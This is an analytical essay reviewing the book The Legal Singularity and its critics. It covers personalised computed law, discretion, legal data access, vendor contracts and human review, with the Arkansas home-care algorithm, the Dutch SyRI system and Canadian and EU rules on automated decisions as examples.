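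The example also shows the value of universality, the principle that the same law applies to everyone. People who live under one law all have an interest in whether it is fair. Weber fears that a system that processes only "pulverized, atomized data points" could make the idea of universal rights unintelligible.

Aidid and Alarie answer that neither principle describes the law we have. According to Markou, they cite research showing that citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to identify what the law says. On universality, they use the legal scholar Angela Harris's criticism of the feminist Catharine MacKinnon to argue that claims about the whole community depend on the silence of some groups within it. They add that tax and negligence law already treat people differently, and that paying attention to people's differences may be a better kind of equality. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity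 (Ch. 5)* states more bluntly that the image of law these critics want to protect is not the reality.

The law's failure to meet an ideal doesn't answer the objection that a new system would abandon that ideal. Courts often fail to treat rich and poor defendants alike. But because they are supposed to, a poor defendant can appeal, a journalist can expose the failure and a legislature can pay for more public defenders. If a system treated each person differently by design, the same disparity would no longer count as a failure.

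The reply does succeed against the narrower claim that computed law would take away predictability people now have, because most people don't have it. But this predictability is the weak form, and Weber already agrees that the technology would improve it. Research on confused jurors doesn't show that governments can stop justifying their rules.

Aidid and Alarie's argument about universality is stronger. A formula that gives the same limit to any two drivers with the same record in the same conditions does apply to everyone, much as an income tax with higher rates for higher incomes does. But a taxpayer can look up her bracket and knows that many others share it. A speed-limit system that used only 30 yes-or-no facts could distinguish more than a billion situations, so a driver might never meet anyone with the same profile and would struggle to show that her limit was unfair. The government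 could reduce this problem by publishing the formula and letting outsiders test it. Personalised law could therefore remain universal, but only if it also kept strong-form predictability.

### Delay, reasons and appeal

Markou makes a different argument in an article published in June 2026. He says that delay, reasons and appeals, which he calls "structured friction", keep law open to change, and that the legal singularity would remove them as if they were waste. He doesn't rely on Weber's principles or claim that legal reasoning has an essence that computers can't capture.

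Markou builds on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished expectations that people revise when events contradict them from expectations that they keep. A forecaster who expects rain and sees sunshine changes the forecast, but when someone steals, courts keep the rule against theft and apply it. They can still change a rule, but they do it separately and slowly, as the parties argue, judges give reasons and higher courts reconsider. Markou worries that a system that updates its directives continuously would treat rules like weather forecasts. If most drivers ignored a speed limit, the software might raise it without anyone debating the change.

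Markou also rejects the claim that computed law would reduce discretion, a decision-maker's authority to choose among the outcomes the rules allow. Aidid and Alarie see this reduction as a major benefit, because discretion can let in bias and inconsistency. Markou replies that discretion would only shift to the people who choose the data, features, thresholds and exceptions. In the speed-limit example, a police officer can no longer let a driver off with a warning, but the designers decide whether age counts, which crash records to use, how much risk is too much and which emergencies to exempt. A driver can ask a court to find that she was doing 75 rather than 95. It will be much harder for her to argue that her limit should have been higher, because courts are used to reviewing decisions, not the design of models.

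The Wisconsin Supreme Court already faced a version of this problem in *State v Loomis* (2016), when it upheld the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Markou argues that such a score changes how judges justify sentences even when they are free to ignore it, because they can point to a validated number instead of the law and the facts. Evidence that judges often override risk scores suggests this change hasn't gone very far. Markou also acknowledges that the older safeguards were at work in *Loomis*, since the defendant could challenge the tool and the court had to respond.

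Aidid expects people whose lives are poorly documented to suffer most. Someone who works for cash and moves often may fit the system's categories badly and receive one unfavourable result after another, none of which looks like a mistake she could challenge.

Markou's argument is strongest on discretion and weakest on delay. A tenant who waits 18 months for a hearing about a broken boiler benefits from the hearing, and other tenants benefit from a published judgment, but the wait itself helps no one. Markou accepts that the present system is slow, expensive and unequal, and that some rapid decisions are justified, yet he still insists that friction is not a drawback. It would be more accurate to say that reasons and appeals take time, and that a faster procedure is an improvement if it keeps them. He also concludes that the legal singularity would be "no longer law", but he allows that real-time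 directives might turn out to be better than legal reasoning, so we can't decide whether to adopt them from this label alone.

The book doesn't directly answer Markou's article, which came out three years later. The reply about building blocks doesn't address his argument, which doesn't depend on computed law using different rules or facts. Markou guesses that Aidid and Alarie would treat the designers' choices as a problem for better institutions to solve. He finds this reasonable but says it concedes his point that the important decisions have moved.

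The authors could make the stronger reply that a model's discretion is easier to test than a person's. Researchers need records of thousands of stops to find out whether police officers are harsher on young drivers, but they can test a model for the same tendency by entering two imaginary drivers who differ only in age. This is an advantage only if outsiders have access to the model and someone has the power to order a change.

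### Legislatures and the argument over what is just

In a democracy, legislators have the best claim to make choices such as how much risk to allow on the roads. The University of Toronto Press table of contents divides Chapter 8's part on AI in legislation into "Drafting Legislation" and "Normative Contributions and Second-Order Modelling". Alschner reports the claim that AI will help lawmakers write better laws, citing seven pages. He thinks the chapter "only begins to scratch the surface" of how AI may change government.

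Models of a law's effects could help legislators before they vote. A lower speed limit on a main road, for example, slows traffic there but may also send drivers down side streets where children play. But suppose a model finds that the lower limit would save four lives a year and add two million hours a year to drivers' travel time. The legislature would still have to decide whether a life is worth 500,000 hours of other people's time, and it couldn't settle that with more traffic data.

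Aidid and Alarie accept that citizens will still have to argue over what is just. Their 2023 presentation, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, even lists "more rigorous debate" among the gains from the legal singularity. They could be right, because a system of microdirectives needs a precise goal. Politicians who now promise roads that are both safe and fast would have to say how much speed they would give up for safety.

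It is harder to see how the debate would reach every choice that matters. Blue J's summary of chapter 4 says that complete law must "trade off appropriately" among competing policy goals, but citizens disagree about what is appropriate. Even if they agreed on a goal such as safe roads, designers would still have to decide whether to minimise deaths, injuries or crashes, and each choice could produce different limits. Markou points out that such decisions tend to be made while software is being developed and bought, when democratic institutions have little control. Voters would also be slow to correct the system, because elections come every four years and its instructions can change every minute.

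## Who controls the tools and how they would be held to account

Voters have even less influence over legal software when a private company owns it. Aidid and Alarie's complaint that unclear law favours the strong also applies to unequal access to legal texts. In the EY interview, Aidid said that law is a system of texts, so the person with privileged access to them "kind of runs the table". He cited a remark that the only limit on Abraham Lincoln's legal practice was the number of books he could carry on his horse. A small legal aid office that can't pay for a database is limited in the same way today. Alarie added that the advantage compounds because strong parties use the law to entrench their position.

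Chapter 2 of the book is about access to legal information. According to *The Evolution of Legal Information*, Blue J's summary of the chapter, searchable databases have helped the public engage with case law, but access is still limited and expensive, which makes the legal process harder to scrutinise. The University of Toronto Press table of contents lists a section headed "An Open Source Movement?", but Blue J's summary includes no plan for opening up the data.

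Cheap prediction would help the legal aid office, but it could also move power from lawyers to software companies. Alschner notes that the book compares legal services to "credence goods", whose quality customers can't judge, which gives market power to the experts who sell them. Predictions are credence goods too, because a tenant whose app gives her a 40 per cent chance of beating her landlord can't tell whether a better model would give her 60. If the landlord's lawyers can buy the better model, they will know more about her chances than she does.

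### Legal data

Developers of prediction tools need judgments in bulk. Canadians can read cases free on CanLII, a non-profit website that the country's law societies manage through their federation (Slaw, *What Does It Really Mean to “Free the Law”?*). But CanLII restricts bulk downloads. Wallace and Rehaag (2025), in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, argue that this restriction gives well-resourced organisations the best new tools and leaves the public with second-rate ones. Their project, Access to Algorithmic Justice, publishes an open collection as an alternative.

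In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway, a start-up that it accused of copying its collection in bulk to build a legal chatbot. Caseway answered that court decisions are public. In the United States, Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, sued Ross Intelligence for training a rival research tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of the points of law in a case. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's argument that this was fair use, and Ross appealed. The ruling left the judgments themselves free for anyone to use, but a newcomer that can't train on existing summaries has to pay lawyers to read the cases, as the big publishers did long ago.

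Open data would help newcomers, but it would not make everyone equal. Alschner points out that government holds more legal data than anyone else. Suppose a tax authority has 1,000 disputes about a deduction, settles 950 and takes 50 to court. It can train a model on all 1,000, while taxpayers' advisers can use only the 50 published judgments. The authority would know which arguments usually lead it to settle, and the taxpayer could not learn that from any open collection of judgments.

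### Vendors and public contracts

Aidid told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog in 2023 that vendors were building tools one problem at a time. One company might make a product for bankruptcy lawyers while another sold an algorithm exclusively to police departments. He worried that nobody was considering the tools' combined effects, or which ones needed more study before being used. His description also fits Blue J, which sold separate tools for tax and employment law.

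Markou thinks the book's programme would make the problem worse. He argues that access to the contracts, data partnerships and management of models behind legal software is even more unequal than access to the courts. For example, the public can attend a trial and read the judgment, but cannot attend the negotiations between a police force and its supplier over what a risk score will measure.

This is a strong objection to the way governments usually buy software, but they could instead publish the contracts and let outsiders test the product, or pay for public alternatives. Queen's Law reports that Samuel Dahan, who directs its Conflict Analytics Lab, has received $498,885 in Canadian public money to develop transparent, open-source AI for courts. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure space, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced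 models. Both ideas would make courts less dependent on vendors' claims, but the public would learn little from either about what a police force has bought.

### The right to a human reviewer

Aidid and Alarie's main safeguard is human review, the right to have a person examine and, if necessary, overturn a machine's decision. Alarie compares it to commercial flight, where software does much of the work but he feels more comfortable with pilots in the front. He would likewise want to appeal to a person if he thought an algorithm had missed something or treated him unfairly. He expects some appeals to claim that the algorithm itself is biased, and thinks the law would improve faster as a result.

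The comparison with a pilot supports a stronger safeguard than the appeal Alarie asks for. A pilot is on board from take-off and can take the controls before anything goes wrong, while a person who hears an appeal steps in only after the damage is done, and only if somebody complains. Alarie also doesn't say who would pay for the appeal, how long people would have to file it or whether the original decision would take effect in the meantime. Whether the right is worth having can depend on these details. In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud and gave them only a few days to respond.

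Alarie also compared law to chess. He told EY that a grandmaster working with a computer used to beat either one alone, but that grandmasters now add nothing to the best programs. He expects law to take much longer to reach that point. If accuracy were the only reason for human review, that reason would disappear once models became better than the reviewers. Aidid's reasons for keeping people involved should last longer. He thinks people still have to contribute mercy, empathy and procedural justice.

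### Design, disclosure and coordination

Aidid suggests that nurses and other workers help design tools so that mistakes come to light before they hurt anyone. This fits the remedy in chapter 9 of the book, which, according to Blue J's summary, *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 9)*, is for designers to take more of the social context into account. The book rejects altering data to counter discrimination for practical reasons. Nobody knows exactly how distorted the data is, and therefore how far to correct it, and altered data makes it harder to test a tool against what really happened. But a vendor or agency would have to invite the nurses, and Aidid's proposal would not oblige it to follow their advice. Blue J's summary adds that the company monitors and tests its own data, but doesn't mention any outside check.

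Aidid identifies a problem with trade secrets but doesn't propose a rule. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case about COMPAS scores, faced this problem. Reason reported that he received six years in prison for eluding police after the tool rated him high risk, and that his lawyer wanted access to the proprietary algorithm. The state's Supreme Court didn't grant access, but it required future reports to warn judges about the score's limits.

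A court could protect a company's secrets and still test its product, for example by giving the code to an independent expert under a confidentiality order. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2025, in a case about an automated credit check in Austria. It ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

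To counter piecemeal development, Aidid wants law firms, bar associations and courts to discuss together which tools the profession needs and what safeguards they require. He told 3 Geeks that there should be people "sitting atop that structure", but also that he wasn't suggesting central planning. It is hard to have both, because each of these bodies controls only part of the system. A bar association can discipline a lawyer, a judge can exclude evidence and a law firm can refuse to buy a product, but none of them can stop a police department from using a tool. A legislature can, but Aidid included legislatures only as a "maybe".

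Neither author claimed to have settled these questions. Alarie said the book asks many of them and provides "far fewer answers". When Aidid spoke to Canadian Lawyer around the book's release, he was still asking what the right structures would be and what limits the tools should have.

### Home care in Arkansas

Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 8)* lists uses of AI that the book recommends to governments, including identifying who is eligible for benefits and detecting fraud. According to EY's host, the book also discusses a case where each of these uses failed, in Arkansas and the Netherlands respectively.

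Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to judge how much care each person needed, but in 2016 the state decided to use an algorithm instead. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Aidid cites a question about foot pain. People who answered yes were more likely to get help, so amputees and paralysed people who truthfully answered no could lose out.

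Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order blocking use of the algorithm because officials had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. A trial judge struck the scheme down the following year. The litigation also uncovered errors in the software, which did not account for diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error alone gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

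A nurse on the design team would probably have caught the foot pain question, and an amputee would have caught it faster. But neither would likely have found the coding errors, because any one patient's total could look plausible. A human reviewer would have needed the power to set the hours herself, as well as access to the code or to many patients' results. The algorithm was stopped by a legal aid office that could demand records and a court that could give the state orders.

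The case also weakens the argument for leaving such decisions to agencies. *The Automated Administrative State* points out that the usual justification for giving agencies power is that they have expertise and discretion that legislatures lack. But officials who automate their decisions have sometimes admitted in open court that they lack both expertise and discretion.

### Benefit fraud in the Netherlands

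EY's host described the Dutch example only as an AI system that looked for benefit fraud and targeted the poor and disadvantaged. That description best fits SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Markou also cites. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, taxes, debts and benefits, and flagged people for investigation. The authorities used it only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. They kept the risk model secret and had no duty to tell people it had flagged them, so it is hard to know how many people were wronged.

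In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government then stopped using SyRI. Someone who never learned that SyRI had flagged her couldn't have requested a human review. She needed disclosure first, and Aidid and Alarie are less specific about disclosure than about any other safeguard.

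SyRI is easy to confuse with a larger Dutch scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. In that case, a risk model selected some applications for officials to check by hand. But Amnesty International found that the officials were not told why the model had picked a family, which left them little chance of spotting its mistakes.

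### How well people catch machine errors

Research on human oversight gives more reason for doubt. Ben Green, an American researcher, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one.

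Judges often override risk scores, but overriding a tool doesn't necessarily correct an error. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and a reviewer overrides 20 of them at random. On average, she corrects two mistakes and creates 18 new ones. To do better, she needs a way to tell which decisions are wrong, such as information the tool lacks. Alarie's reason for pairing people with models is also that people can have such information. An official looking at an unexplained risk score lacks it, unlike a nurse who can see that a patient has lost a foot.

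### Binding rules in Canada and the EU

Governments have written rules on some points that Aidid and Alarie leave open. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal departments' systems into four levels by their likely effect on people. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision, and must keep the right to inspect and test a supplier's proprietary software. The inspection requirement goes further on trade secrets than Aidid did in his interviews. But the directive doesn't cover courts, private companies or the provinces, which run most of Canada's health and welfare programmes.

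The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts, or if public authorities use it to decide who gets benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and they must stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

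Canada has no equivalent law. Aidid called the country's AI regulation "pretty bare bones" in *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a Canada School of Public Service talk for public servants. A bill that included a general AI law died before the last federal election, and for now he sees privacy, negligence and constitutional law as a "shadow regulator". He also made his own comparison with air travel, which depends on flight schools and a government regulator as well as pilots. This improves on Alarie's version because it includes a regulator, which can ground an unsafe aircraft before anyone boards it.

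In *Reflections by Abdi Aidid* (Canada School of Public Service, 2026), Aidid suggested that people will worry less about how AI works once they have predictable rules and somewhere to turn when it fails, just as drivers can go to a mechanic. But someone whose hours of care are set by faulty code may never find out about the error, whereas a driver usually notices when the brakes fail.

Aidid prefers AI laws that start from broad standards, such as "build safely" and "be accountable", because legislators can't foresee what the technology will become. He expects courts to fill in the details over time. This is a sensible way to regulate fast-changing technology, but it relies on the kind of law that the book wants computers to replace. Under such standards, a vendor might learn exactly what "build safely" requires only after its product has harmed someone who can afford to sue.
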